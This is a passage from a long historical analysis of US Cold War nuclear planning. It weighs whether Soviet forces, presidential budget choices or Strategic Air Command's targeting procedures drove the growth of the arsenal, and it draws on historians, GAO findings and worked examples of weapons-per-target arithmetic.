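Counting fire damage might not have reduced the arsenal. Planners could have used the spare weapons to raise the chance of destroying other targets, as the guidance for SIOP-63 allowed. The blast frame better explains why the military kept an inflated estimate of its needs for so long. Planners left fire out because they thought nobody could predict it, and they kept leaving it out after Brode had given them a method for doing so.

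## The view that Soviet forces and presidential choices drove the growth

The Soviet threat grew a great deal during the 1950s, unlike the error from counting only blast. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet Union had about 3,300 nuclear weapons by 1962, thirteen years after its first atomic test. Its conventional forces in Europe also far outweighed those of the Western allies. On this view, presidents judged that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to counter both dangers than more soldiers, and paid for factories to make them. The planners in Nebraska then worked with an arsenal that presidents had already largely chosen.

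This view also accounts for growth in weapons that were never meant for SAC's targets, which did not depend on SAC inflating its target list. In 1952 the NATO allies agreed at Lisbon to raise large conventional forces, but by the end of 1954 they had not done so. NATO then planned to use nuclear weapons "from the outset" of a Soviet attack. According to Rosenberg's essay for the Naval Historical Center, the number of nuclear weapons set aside for NATO's commanders rose from 80 in 1952 to more than 3,500 in 1958.

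### Truman builds the factories

In 1949 the armed forces were preparing to ask for a "sharp acceleration" of the atomic weapons programme. In a letter published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, President Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission whether the expansion was necessary and how it would affect foreign policy. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the commission's panel of scientists, had no military budget to defend, but it also favoured looking for more output. In its report, the committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb but said it was "not satisfied" that production was at its best or highest level.

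In April 1950 a National Security Council paper, NSC 68, predicted that Soviet forces would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack on American territory by 1954 or 1955. Holloway recounts that its call for a rapid build-up seemed unrealistic until the Korean War began in June. That August, Truman ordered a study of how to make more bomb material. The study led to a new uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and three more reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, at a total cost of $1.4 billion.

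In January 1952 Truman approved a second, larger expansion. The Joint Chiefs had asked for 50% more plutonium and 150% more highly enriched uranium than the first expansion would provide. According to the record published by the Office of the Historian, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett explained that they had drawn up this requirement in response to a request from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. He said planners had also fitted the proposal to what was feasible and affordable. At least in this case, then, the requirement was not based solely on a list of targets. Truman announced the programme three days later, with $5–6 billion of contracts to follow, in a statement held by the Truman Library (1952). In May, Truman (1952) urged a Senate subcommittee to fund it "without delay".

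The first Savannah River reactor started up in December 1953, and the Atomic Energy Commission expected the new uranium plants to be fully operating by July 1956. Much of the stockpile's growth under President Eisenhower therefore came from factories that Truman had ordered. Better designs further increased the number of weapons these factories could supply, because hydrogen bombs needed less fissionable material per weapon. If a plant makes two and a half times as much material and each bomb needs half as much, it can supply five times as many bombs.

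Once the plants were running, the number of weapons kept growing unless a president ordered a cut. Late in 1953, production of enriched uranium was 27% above the president's directive. Rosenberg also writes that the growing stockpile "fueled" growth in the forces that delivered the weapons. This is some of the better evidence that what the country had already built gave it reasons to build more, though it concerns factories rather than target lists.

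### Eisenhower's bargain

The defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, and Eisenhower thought it was damaging the economy. His "New Look" policy, which he adopted in October 1953 as NSC 162/2, relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter a large Soviet attack. NSC 162/2 gave a less alarming assessment than NSC 68. It described a general war as unlikely in the near future and predicted a long rivalry in which economic strength would matter most. The Cato Institute (2013), a Washington think tank, describes the policy as a cheap way of protecting allies, at least while the Soviet arsenal remained small and vulnerable. The Air Force gained the most, and its budget rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960.

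Soviet leaders made a similar choice after Stalin's death in 1953, cutting their conventional forces and relying more on nuclear weapons. In December 1959 they created a separate service for strategic missiles. The Soviet Union had no SAC and no rivalry like the one between the US Air Force and Navy. Both governments shifted from soldiers to nuclear weapons despite having such different institutions, which suggests that cost was a strong reason.

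Eisenhower also turned down chances to limit how the military would use the weapons. In October 1953 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Arthur Radford, proposed a graduated policy that would start with enemy forces in the field and attack more widely only if the Soviet Union did. Eisenhower preferred the existing wording, which made nuclear weapons as available as "other munitions". In 1956 the Chiefs disagreed about whether a war in Europe could stay limited. The Secretary of Defense, apparently with Eisenhower's agreement, ruled that in a general war the United States would use atomic weapons from the start. After Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev threatened Western rights in Berlin in November 1958, Eisenhower consistently denied that a war in Europe could remain conventional. Soviet troops greatly outnumbered Western ones around the city, so he had little else to threaten the Soviet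 Union with.

Eisenhower's decisions explain why the United States relied on nuclear weapons, but not why it needed so many. According to a 1952 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, even about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs would be "of the greatest possible significance", and it would be "disastrous" if the Soviet Union got them first. The memorandum did not state that 100 would be enough, but fear of a rival with 100 hydrogen bombs falls far short of explaining the 18,638 nuclear weapons of 1960.

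The bargain also became worse as the Soviet arsenal grew, because defending Europe with nuclear weapons put American cities at greater risk, but Eisenhower kept to it.

### The case for counterforce

Even a strong deterrent might fail, through miscalculation or in a crisis. If it did, any Soviet missile or bomber destroyed on the ground could not hit an American city. This is the argument for damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy can do by destroying its weapons first. Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen (1959) made the case at RAND in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, while the Navy was promoting finite deterrence. They thought preparation could make a nuclear war significantly less disastrous, though they did not expect the United States to come out "unscathed".

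Wohlstetter and Rowen also doubted that the prospect of about ten million Soviet deaths would be enough to deter an attack, as supporters of a small force seemed to think it would. They argued that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice as many people in the Second World War and had recovered. In a crisis, a Soviet leader who expected an American first strike to kill 150 million people might prefer to attack first and accept ten million deaths in return. The United States therefore had to be able to threaten far more than ten million deaths, even after absorbing a surprise attack.

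This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the counterforce weapons the paper recommended would also make an American first strike look more likely. The greater the Soviet fear of such a strike, the more retaliation the United States would have to threaten to outweigh that fear. RAND worked for the Air Force, and the paper concluded that the strategic budget should grow and that the Air Force should keep the major role. But it also recommended spending relatively more on protecting weapons and communications than on bombers and missiles, so it was not simply arguing for more weapons.

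Counterforce targets change with the enemy's forces, as Leitenberg explains in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (1985), so planners have a legitimate reason to lengthen the list when the enemy builds more missiles. The weapons needed can also grow much faster than the enemy's forces. Suppose N enemy missiles are on the ground, each American weapon has a probability p of destroying one, and the planner wants no more than S to survive. With independent weapons spread evenly, the number required is:

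weapons = N × ln(S / N) / ln(1 − p)

The table takes p as 50% and S as 25.

| Enemy missiles | Weapons for each | Weapons required | Missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 25 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 25 |
| 400 | 4 | 1,600 | 25 |

When the enemy's missiles quadruple, the requirement grows eightfold, even though the planner has kept the same goal and padded no estimates, because the planner has to cover more missiles and be surer of destroying each one. The requirement should fall just as steeply when the enemy's missiles decrease. If the enemy went from 200 missiles back to 100, an honest planner would give up 400 weapons.

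The enemy can also raise the requirement by hardening its silos, without adding a missile. Leitenberg notes that a moderately accurate American warhead might have a good chance against a silo built to withstand 300 pounds of pressure per square inch, and probably almost none against one hardened to 2,000. By his account, the United States had lost much of its counterforce capability by the mid-1970s because Soviet forces had grown and hardened, even though American forces had not declined.

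Pentagon studies in the 1960s estimated how many lives damage limitation could save. If the United States had a nationwide civil defence programme and struck first against a medium-sized Soviet missile force, 95 million Americans would die if it had 950 Minuteman missiles, and 58 million if it had 1,950. The extra thousand missiles might have saved 37 million lives, which is a serious argument for buying them. But in September 1963 General Leon Johnson, who ran the government's secret studies of nuclear war, told President Kennedy that American losses would be unacceptable even after an American first strike.

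McNamara then began to judge the size of the force by whether, after a Soviet attack, it could still destroy half of Soviet industry and kill 20 to 25% of the population of large cities. Under this standard, a new Soviet missile mattered only if it threatened the American forces needed for retaliation. The war plan kept its counterforce targets, but McNamara had shown that a government could make its own requirements depend less on enemy missiles. *To Kill Nations*, by the historian Edward Kaplan, follows this change from 1950 to 1965. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's summary of the book, Soviet hydrogen bombs and missiles gradually undermined the Air Force's strategy of winning an atomic war from the air. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly stresses that the Air Force had seriously studied how to fight and win such a war.

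In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Green (2015) argue that American intelligence was much better at tracking Soviet missile submarines and mobile launchers than most experts believed. In a sympathetic review, *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) lists some of the intelligence sources they examine, including underwater listening systems and intercepted signals, and notes how often they rely on words like "likely" and "could have". Critics of counterforce often say that it became hopeless once the Soviet Union deployed these submarines and launchers, because an attacker would struggle to find them. If Long and Green are right, weapons aimed at these forces had a better military purpose than critics allowed. But Ross also warns that other major powers may build more when they see such a capability.

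### The Soviet response

Soviet officials feared an American first strike. In the last days of the Soviet Union, BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet generals, analysts and weapons makers. "Virtually all" of them said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Satellite photographs showed American missile silos standing close together with little protection, and the Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Even when the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, its leaders did not feel secure. Their fear had some basis, because the American war plan consistently included an option to attack first on warning of a Soviet strike.

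The officials also said they had sought more missiles because they thought the United States was trying to keep its lead. This supports Fred Kaplan's account of a loop in which American weapons prompt Soviet ones, which then become American targets.

Former officials may remember their own side as more defensive than it was, but documents from the time give their accounts some support. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American report from 1990, which concluded that Soviet leaders had believed the United States was seeking superiority, possibly to strike first. But these documents concern the early 1980s, two decades after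 the American stockpile grew fastest.

For the earlier period, Holloway finds that each side feared a surprise attack, and that memories of the German invasion and Pearl Harbor made the fear worse. He also thinks Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 more to improve the Soviet strategic position than to defend the island. The United States then had 203 intercontinental missiles and 144 submarine-launched missiles, while the Soviet Union had 36 intercontinental missiles and 72 submarine-launched ones. Soviet intercontinental missiles were too few to explain most of the American growth before 1962. Soviet bombers, air defences and armies might explain more of it.

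Some American strategists reject the idea that Soviet forces were mainly a response to American ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank, complains that critics routinely use this "action-reaction" account to oppose American weapons. A later paper from the institute (2024) describes RAND research that traced Soviet spending to Soviet history. The German invasion had left the Soviet Union inclined to invest in air defence and in nuclear weapons for use in and around Europe. The Soviet army at first controlled the strategic missiles, and it cared less about intercontinental attack than the US Air Force did.

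Holloway offers another reason for the same medium-range weapons, which is that they could reach the overseas bases and aircraft carriers from which American forces threatened Soviet territory. Both explanations may be right, since history and the army's interests could have shaped which weapons the Soviet Union preferred, while American bases gave it targets for them.

Former Soviet officials also told BDM that their country's defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, including some the services did not want, and resisted cuts because of the unemployment they would cause. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully convinced that the industry had so much influence. If the officials were right, some of the missiles American planners counted were built to keep Soviet factories busy.

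The earlier table also shows how a contest between two countries could look like a ratchet inside one of them. Suppose Soviet leaders want at least 50 missiles to survive an American attack, while American planners want no more than 25 to survive. No number of missiles can satisfy both governments. Each time the Soviet Union doubles its force to be safe, the American requirement rises, first from 200 weapons to 600 and then to 1,600. Better planning procedures would not stop this growth as long as both governments kept their aims and could afford to pursue them. But an official in Washington who saw only the American requirement might still blame the planning staff.

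### The bomber and missile gaps

If competition with the Soviet Union drove the targeting requirement, the requirement should have fallen when the threat turned out to be smaller than feared. The other explanation does not predict this. American estimates of Soviet forces twice turned out to be too high.

In 1955 Air Force intelligence forecast that Soviet bombers would soon far outnumber American ones, according to Holloway. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which showed that Soviet rockets could send a warhead between continents. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Eisenhower was sceptical, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign of a rapidly growing missile force, though they covered only part of the country. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the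 United States was ahead.

Several parties stood to gain from the error. A higher estimate of Soviet forces justified a larger Air Force budget. Democrats in Congress used both gaps against Eisenhower, and Kennedy won the presidency in 1960 partly on a promise to close the missile gap. Khrushchev boasted of Soviet superiority because he wanted the West to think him stronger than he was. Holloway says the exaggerated fears arose because Soviet secrecy left Washington without firm information, and that bureaucratic interests "reinforced" them.

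It is harder to show that anyone deliberately inflated the estimates. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, and analysts who remembered that underestimate could have erred on the high side without thinking about budgets. Eisenhower also had an interest, since he wanted to hold spending down, but his doubts about the missile gap proved correct.

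The bomber and missile gaps probably did less to increase the number of nuclear weapons than their fame suggests. Truman had approved both expansions of the factories by January 1952, three years before the first scare, and the stockpile grew fastest under Eisenhower, who did not share the alarm. The gaps may have mattered more for bombers and missiles, and for politics, because they made it politically harder for Eisenhower to announce any limit.

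The end of the missile gap is a better test of whether requirements could fall. The Joint Chiefs' request that would have doubled the stockpile seems a poor example, because Rosenberg's sources for it include a memorandum of March 1961, before the new intelligence arrived. McNamara made his recommendations of September 1961 after that intelligence arrived, and he still proposed a large missile force for 1965. He could reasonably reply that he had to plan for the Soviet forces of 1965, which were expanding. But if a planner responds to every lower estimate of current forces by forecasting future growth, he will rarely find a reason to ask for less.

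Some of Kennedy's officials drew a more aggressive conclusion. Over the summer of 1961, staff in the White House and the Pentagon examined whether a small surprise attack could destroy the Soviet nuclear force, now that they knew how small it was. They imagined ten B-52 bombers flying through gaps in the air defences at night, at 500 feet, timed to coincide with missile strikes. They estimated that at most two Soviet intercontinental missiles would survive, and that retaliation against American cities would kill at most nine million people. Further analysis found that if Soviet forces were on alert, Soviet attacks on American and West European cities could kill more than 100 million. The Joint Chiefs apparently received the study in September, but it seems to have had no effect on the next war plan.

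## Did weapons follow targets, or targets follow weapons?

The competing explanations for the arsenal's growth differ on whether targets or weapons should have come first. If the arsenal grew in response to Soviet forces, targets should have come first. The Soviet Union would build an airfield, American intelligence would find it, a command would ask for a weapon to destroy it, and the weapon would arrive some years later. Weapons should have come first if the arsenal grew because the services were rivals, or because presidents built bomb factories when nuclear weapons were cheaper than soldiers. Planners would then have looked for targets for the weapons they had.

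Rosenberg's account of the planning process also begins with targets, so evidence that targets came first can't by itself show whether SAC's procedures or the Soviet threat drove the growth. A historian would also need to know whether the targets added to the list had only recently appeared in the Soviet Union. If the process sustained itself for long, the numbers of targets and weapons should have risen together, with growth in each used to justify growth in the other. Eden's explanation is compatible with either order, because counting only blast raises the number of weapons per target at any date.

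### Comparing the numbers

People who write about nuclear planning use the word "target" for both installations and ground zeros. Because one ground zero may cover several installations, a target list can gain many installations without gaining any ground zeros. Weapon counts also differ, because some include the weapons a war plan assigned and others the weapons the forces could carry.

*To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives 1971 figures for SIOP-4, the war plan then in force. Kristensen puts the number of targets at some 16,000 in the mid-1980s and about 7,000 in 1991. *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* (Los Angeles Times, April 1991) reported that there were about 8,500 targets and 12,000 weapons before a Pentagon review shortened the list.

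| Date | Installations or "targets" | Ground zeros | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 study of needs for 1959 | 5,975 (intelligence forecast) | 3,400 | censored |
| 1961, SIOP-62 | 3,729 | 1,060 | 3,267 |
| 1971, SIOP-4 | 6,500 | not known | 4,200 |
| Mid-1980s | 16,000 | not known | not known |
| 1991, before the review's cuts | 8,500 | not known | 12,000 |
| 1991, after the cuts | 7,000 | not known | not known |

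Between 1961 and 1971 the number of installations rose by 74% and the number of weapons in the plan by only 29%, which fits the view that weapons followed targets. Some of the new targets were certainly real. In October 1960 the planners could not aim at Soviet intercontinental missile bases because, according to the National Security Archive, the United States did not know where they were. Satellites soon found them, and the Soviet Union built many more.

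From 1971 to 1991 the order seems to reverse. Targets rose by 31% while weapons almost tripled. This comparison is weaker, because the 1991 figure of 12,000 weapons is close to the total that American bombers and long-range missiles could carry, and commanders would have held some in reserve. But even if they had held back a third, the remaining 8,000 would be nearly twice the 1971 figure.

The figure of 16,000 targets for the mid-1980s is hard to reconcile with a Los Angeles Times report on the 1991 cut to the SIOP. That cut removed well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. The newspaper reported that the number of targets had fallen only twice before, by less each time. A fall from 16,000 to 8,500 in a few years would have been far larger than any of these cuts. The 16,000 figure may therefore be a count of something broader than the 8,500 figure, and it is poor evidence of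 growth or decline.

### What the 1971 plan shows about long lists

SIOP-4 sorted targets into three groups. The first was nuclear forces outside cities, together with the highest military and political control centres. The second was other military forces outside cities, such as barracks and tactical airfields. The third was nuclear forces in cities and 70% of urban industry. The president could choose among five attacks, which combined these groups for a pre-emptive strike or for retaliation.

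| Attack option in 1971 | Installations | Weapons | Weapons per installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive: nuclear forces | 1,700 | 3,200 | 1.9 |
| Pre-emptive: nuclear and other military forces | 2,200 | 3,500 | 1.6 |
| Pre-emptive: all three groups | 6,500 | 4,200 | 0.6 |
| Retaliatory: nuclear and other military forces | 2,100 | 3,200 | 1.5 |
| Retaliatory: all three groups | 6,400 | 4,000 | 0.6 |

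Adding the cities to the pre-emptive attack almost tripled the number of installations but took only 700 more weapons, or one for every six installations. Factories and railway yards stand close together, so one explosion could cover several. The cities may have taken more than 700 weapons if planners also moved some from military targets. At these rates, removing half of the 4,300 urban installations from the list would have saved about 350 weapons, while removing half of the 1,700 in the first group would have saved 1,600. One therefore can't tell much about how many weapons a target list needs from its length alone.

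The breakdown partly supports the view that Soviet forces drove requirements, since about three-quarters of the weapons in the largest attack could have gone to the first group. But two-thirds of the installations were in the third group, and Soviet missile building cannot explain most of those. Better intelligence or broader criteria for listing a factory might explain them.

In a 1971 study that Burr published, a government committee under Henry Kissinger concluded that American forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability" and so could not significantly limit damage to the United States or its allies. If planners had started from the goal of limiting damage, they would have asked for a larger force or given up the task. The 1971 plan aimed weapons at Soviet nuclear forces anyway, which is what planners would have done if they had started from the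 weapons they had.

### Evidence for each order

The best evidence that targets came first is from the early years, when war plans called for more atomic bombs than the country had. Planners had also listed hundreds of airfields as targets by 1955, before most of the stockpile's growth. In its 1956 study, Strategic Air Command wrote that recent revisions to the planned force of bombers and missiles would "not materially change" its weapons requirements, which implies that those requirements depended mainly on the targets.

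In the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still starting with targets and working toward weapons. In an undated paper, they proposed a study that would project the hardened targets of fiscal year 1966 and then determine the number and types of weapons needed to attack them. The study was also to provide "adequate justification to support this weapons stockpile". The Chiefs may have been asking for careful reasoning, or they may already have had a rough idea of the answer they wanted.

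In the war plan, by contrast, targets followed weapons. General Decker complained that SIOP-62 simply reflected the forces available, and the plan's size supports him. In November 1960 the minimum target list had about 750 ground zeros, but the finished plan had 1,060. The additions included some air defences, targets that theatre commanders wanted destroyed to protect their own forces, and others that the planners considered of major importance. Under their rules, the planners had to use all their alert forces, and the longer list gave them more targets for those weapons.

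In a 1964 review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted Decker's description but did not share his objection. They wrote that the SIOP was "a capabilities plan" whose results depended on the available forces, how planners used them, and the current threat. The guidance for SIOP-64 had been based on higher reliability figures for American missiles than the planners finally used. The Chiefs thought it fortunate that the guidance was broad, because the weaker force might not have met more specific goals. They treated the lower reliability as a reason to keep the goals broad rather than to order more missiles, so the planning process did not always turn shortfalls into demands for more weapons.

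A plan for using existing weapons has to start from those weapons, because a plan that relied on unbuilt missiles would be useless in a war. Decker's remark therefore shows how the staff in Nebraska worked, but not why the arsenal grew.

The Los Angeles Times offers more direct evidence about growth, reporting that the Pentagon had for decades expanded the target list "to keep pace with nuclear warhead production". Even after the two earlier cuts, planners quickly found new targets for weapons that technological advances had added to the arsenal. A former senior Pentagon official complained that they seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole". This favours the explanations in which budgets and weapons production came before targets. However, the newspaper's sources were mostly unnamed, and some supported the reforms then under way and so had reason to make the old practice sound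 mindless. They also gave no example of a particular weapon and the target found for it.

Officials closer to the planning described both causes. A historian on the staff of Strategic Air Command, writing about the war plans of 1973 and 1974, attributed past changes in the SIOP mainly to changes in the number and kinds of American weapons and to growth in the number of enemy targets. By then the staff was revising the plan every six months. When it extended one revision for another six months, it just added the weapons and targets that had appeared since that revision took effect. This fits the prediction that weapons and targets rose together, but it doesn't show that either caused the other.

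### From this year's plan to the next requirement

GAO's 1991 account is the main evidence against a simple loop in which planners found targets for spare weapons and those targets then justified more weapons. GAO called the link between the war plan and weapons requirements "indirect", so adding a target to the current plan did not in itself lead to an order for another weapon. The planning staff looked several years ahead, while the officials who set requirements looked 5 to 10 years ahead or more and considered future threats, policy changes, new technology and likely budgets.

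But SAC still started from the current plan's targets when it projected its future needs. This could carry an earlier excess into the next request, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose SAC has 100 important targets and needs two weapons for each, but Congress pays for 240 weapons instead of 200. The planners aim the 40 spare weapons at 20 minor supply depots. When SAC next projects its needs, it starts from 120 targets, adds ten new missile sites, removes five abandoned airfields, and asks for 250 weapons to cover 125 targets. If the planners had left the spare weapons in storage, SAC would have started from 100 targets and asked for 210 weapons.

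| | Spare weapons left in storage | Spare weapons aimed at depots |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in the current plan | 100 | 120 |
| Targets in the projection | 105 | 125 |
| Weapons requested | 210 | 250 |

To correct the excess, a planner would have to ask whether each depot had been worth a weapon in the first place. Removing threats that had faded would not correct it, because the depots were never much of a threat and are still there.

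There is some evidence for both steps. The Los Angeles Times reported that new weapons got new targets, and GAO reported that current targets shaped future requirements. But the released records don't show a real target going through both steps, and the long delay between them would make one hard to spot. If planners added a depot to the list in 1975, the weapon it helped justify might not have appeared until 1985, so comparing the number of targets and weapons in the same year would miss the connection.

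### When only the estimate changed

GAO found that only one of several changes in the estimated hardness of Soviet targets resulted from Soviet work. This comes close to an experiment, because in the other cases American estimates changed while the targets stayed the same.

A revision like this could double the number of warheads required, even if the silo itself had not changed. Suppose a warhead has an 80% chance of reaching a Soviet silo and an 80% chance of destroying it if it does, for an overall chance of 64%. By the damage formula, a planner who wants to be 90% sure of destroying the silo needs 2.25 warheads. Analysts then decide that the silo is harder than they thought and that a warhead that reaches it has only a 50% chance of destroying it. The overall chance falls to 40%, and the planner needs 4.5 warheads. GAO noted that officials might respond to a higher estimate of hardness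 by asking for either more weapons or an improved one.

If requirements depended only on what the Soviet Union did, these revisions should have made no difference. But they could justify more weapons, which supports the view that the planning process itself helped raise requirements. They give less support to the view that service rivalry was responsible, because the Defense Intelligence Agency made the estimates and had no bombers or missiles to protect.

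A defender of the planners could fairly reply that the silos had been that hard all along and the analysts were only correcting their estimates. If so, an honest planner should ask for more weapons when the estimate rises and fewer when it falls. GAO did not report how many of the revisions went up, or whether anyone changed an order as a result, so the finding shows only that requirements could rise without Soviet action. If officials asked for more weapons after the upward revisions but kept the same number after the downward ones, that would be evidence of a ratchet.

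### How the record does on the three tests

Planners clearly raised their goals when they had reasons to want more weapons, but the evidence is mixed on whether the goals outlasted those reasons. The target list sometimes shrank. The strongest example of a goal outlasting its reason is the multiple-warhead missile, which can send each of its warheads to a different target. According to the Naval Historical Center, McNamara left office in 1968 calling for nearly 6,000 such warheads by 1976, to counter an anti-missile system that he expected the Soviet Union to deploy. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each of them to two small anti-missile sites. This largely removed the original reason, yet by 1991 American missiles could carry 7,506 warheads. Soviet forces had also grown by then, which may have provided a new reason.

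The two earlier cuts in the target list also suggest that any ratchet effect could be reversed. Officials shortened the list, but new weapons then gave planners a reason to lengthen it again, so cutting targets without cutting weapons would have had only a temporary effect.

The third claim, that existing weapons became a reason to build more, is plausible but unproven. Planners expanded the war plan to use the available weapons, and SAC based its future target lists on that plan. But the early requirements rose before there were many weapons to find targets for, so this loop can't have started the growth. It more plausibly explains why the number of weapons in the war plan kept rising after the 1960s.

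Closed records could settle much of this. Censors have removed the total number of ground zeros from the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff's history of SIOP-63, as Burr notes, and most of the figures from its history for 1973–74. The staff's history for 1972–73 has appendices on weapons, damage expectancy and earlier versions of SIOP-4. A complete set of figures would show whether ground zeros increased when new missiles entered service, even if intelligence had found no new targets. The number of Soviet bombers had declined slightly by January 1974, and the next few target lists would show whether planners removed any airfields in response.

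Historians would then need SAC's projections of future targets, to see whether SAC carried minor targets forward into its requests. They would also need the yearly memoranda on producing weapons and bomb material that McNamara wrote to the president from 1964 to 1968. These were still classified when Rosenberg looked for them in the 1990s.

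## What cut the target list, and what failed to

Several presidents and defence secretaries tried to shrink the war plan. *The Bomb Still Ticks* (Perkovich, 2020), a review of Fred Kaplan's 2020 history *The Bomb*, describes a recurring pattern. A new president is briefed on the plan, finds the scale of death shocking, and has his civilian advisers order changes. The changes seem to work, but his successor finds that the plan still aims more weapons at more targets than he can accept. Kaplan's book draws partly on interviews with officials.

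McNamara's limit on the number of missiles held for decades, though it did not limit warheads. Orders to plan smaller attacks had much less effect. The plan shrank sharply only after a few civilians got hold of the planners' manual and went through the targets one by one.

### McNamara's options

In Kaplan's account, quoted in Energy Skeptic's *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!*, Daniel Ellsberg proposed an alternative to SIOP-62 early in the Kennedy administration. Ellsberg was one of the few civilians who had studied the military's nuclear command system in detail. He wanted the president to be able to attack Soviet military targets without attacking cities, leave China alone if it was not in the war, and hold back some weapons as a threat.

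General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had two objections. A Soviet attack might destroy any weapons the United States held back, and limiting an attack would help only if the Soviet Union limited its own. The first objection weakened as missiles moved to submarines. The second was harder to answer, and Lemnitzer's successors were still raising it decades later.

SIOP-63 gave McNamara some of the choices he wanted, but its guidance kept the goal of a 90% chance of severe damage to the main nuclear targets. Every later defence secretary also ordered an option that spared cities. In the 1980s, an informant told Franklin Miller, a civilian official in the Pentagon, that the planners' "no-cities" option exempted only 24 urban areas, so many large cities remained targets. The planners also defined an urban area as a circle containing 95% of a city's population. Factories and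 headquarters outside the circle did not count as urban, even if bombing them would devastate the city.

Kaplan treats these definitions as word games. The planners did have a real difficulty, because an officer ordered to destroy a headquarters and spare the city around it could not fully do both. But he could have told Washington about the conflict, which definitions like these hid.

### Why the ceiling on missiles held

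McNamara had more success limiting the number of missiles. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles, and he held it to 1,000. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought even 1,000 was too many. He argued that the number was based on old estimates of Soviet missile strength. Air Force intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union had 200 intercontinental missiles, but satellite photographs had shown four. Kaysen also argued that a large American force might push the Soviet Union into a crash programme of its own.

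Although McNamara accepted Kaysen's analysis, he said he couldn't recommend fewer than 1,000 missiles without provoking a rebellion by the Joint Chiefs. This is unusually direct evidence that a goal remained after the reason for it was gone, because the man who set the goal admitted it. But he had also cut the Air Force's request by more than half, so the number could go down as well as up.

McNamara then needed a rule that would stop the Joint Chiefs from asking for more, which counterforce could not do. He chose assured destruction, which required US forces to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and industry. The National Security Archive (2011) gives those shares as 30% and 50%. McNamara later lowered the population figure.

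Cities suited this purpose because, as Leitenberg points out, they don't move and their number hardly changes. If 400 weapons must reach Soviet cities, and half of the American force would survive a Soviet attack and get through, the United States needs 800 weapons. That number stays the same if the Soviet Union doubles its missiles, unless the new missiles lower the share that would survive. If that share falls to a quarter, the United States needs 1,600. The ceiling therefore depended on having forces that were hard to destroy, such as missiles on submarines.

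Assured destruction governed how many missiles the Pentagon bought, but the planners still aimed them at Soviet forces. Tannenwald (2020) writes in *Reining in Nuclear War Planners* that McNamara knew his public doctrine was inconsistent with the war plan. He could enforce the ceiling on missile numbers through the budget, without the planners' cooperation, and Congress could count the missiles. But his guidance on targets went to officers in Nebraska, and hardly any civilian saw what they did with it.

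But the ceiling limited missiles, not warheads. McNamara allowed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. In 1991, by GAO's figures, the United States had 1,000 land-based missiles and 592 on submarines, slightly fewer in total than he had allowed. They could carry 7,506 warheads, or almost five each. SALT I, the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union, also froze the number of land-based missiles but let both countries add warheads to them. McNamara had supported multiple warheads as Secretary of Defense, and later told an interviewer, "I think I was wrong". Anyone proposing limits on AI also has to decide what to count.

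### The limited options of the 1970s

Henry Kissinger demanded changes to the war plan soon after he became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. Four years later he complained to a meeting of 15 officials that they had "come to no conclusions". Nixon and then Jimmy Carter signed directives calling for smaller attacks.

Miller later asked an intelligence analyst how many incoming missiles Soviet radar could tell apart before they merged into a blur, and the analyst said 200. The smallest "limited" option in the plan would have launched nearly 1,000. It also used land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, because each group of officers had demanded a part in every option. The missiles would have landed within about half an hour and the bombers would have arrived hours later, so even a Soviet leader who wanted to believe the attack was limited would have struggled to.

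It's less clear whether the new options lengthened the target list. An option that selects targets from an existing list adds nothing to it. But when Carter's advisers learned that the Soviet Union was building underground shelters around Moscow, they ordered plans to strike its leaders directly, which gave planners a reason to look for bunkers. James Schlesinger, an earlier defence secretary, objected that killing the leadership would "destroy all possibilities of restraint".

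More options could also use up more weapons. GAO describes a rule that all the targets assigned to one missile or bomber had to belong to the same option. Suppose a missile carries 10 warheads and a limited option has 12 targets. The planner needs two missiles and has to find targets within that option for the other eight warheads. No released figures show how often this happened.

### How civilians got inside the plan

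By the mid-1980s, the planners were using very demanding standards of damage and arguing that they had too few warheads to destroy the targets that threatened the United States. According to the National Security Archive, civilian and military officials began to suspect that targeting was out of control. They made the plan follow presidential guidance more closely between 1985 and 1988, and a deeper review followed.

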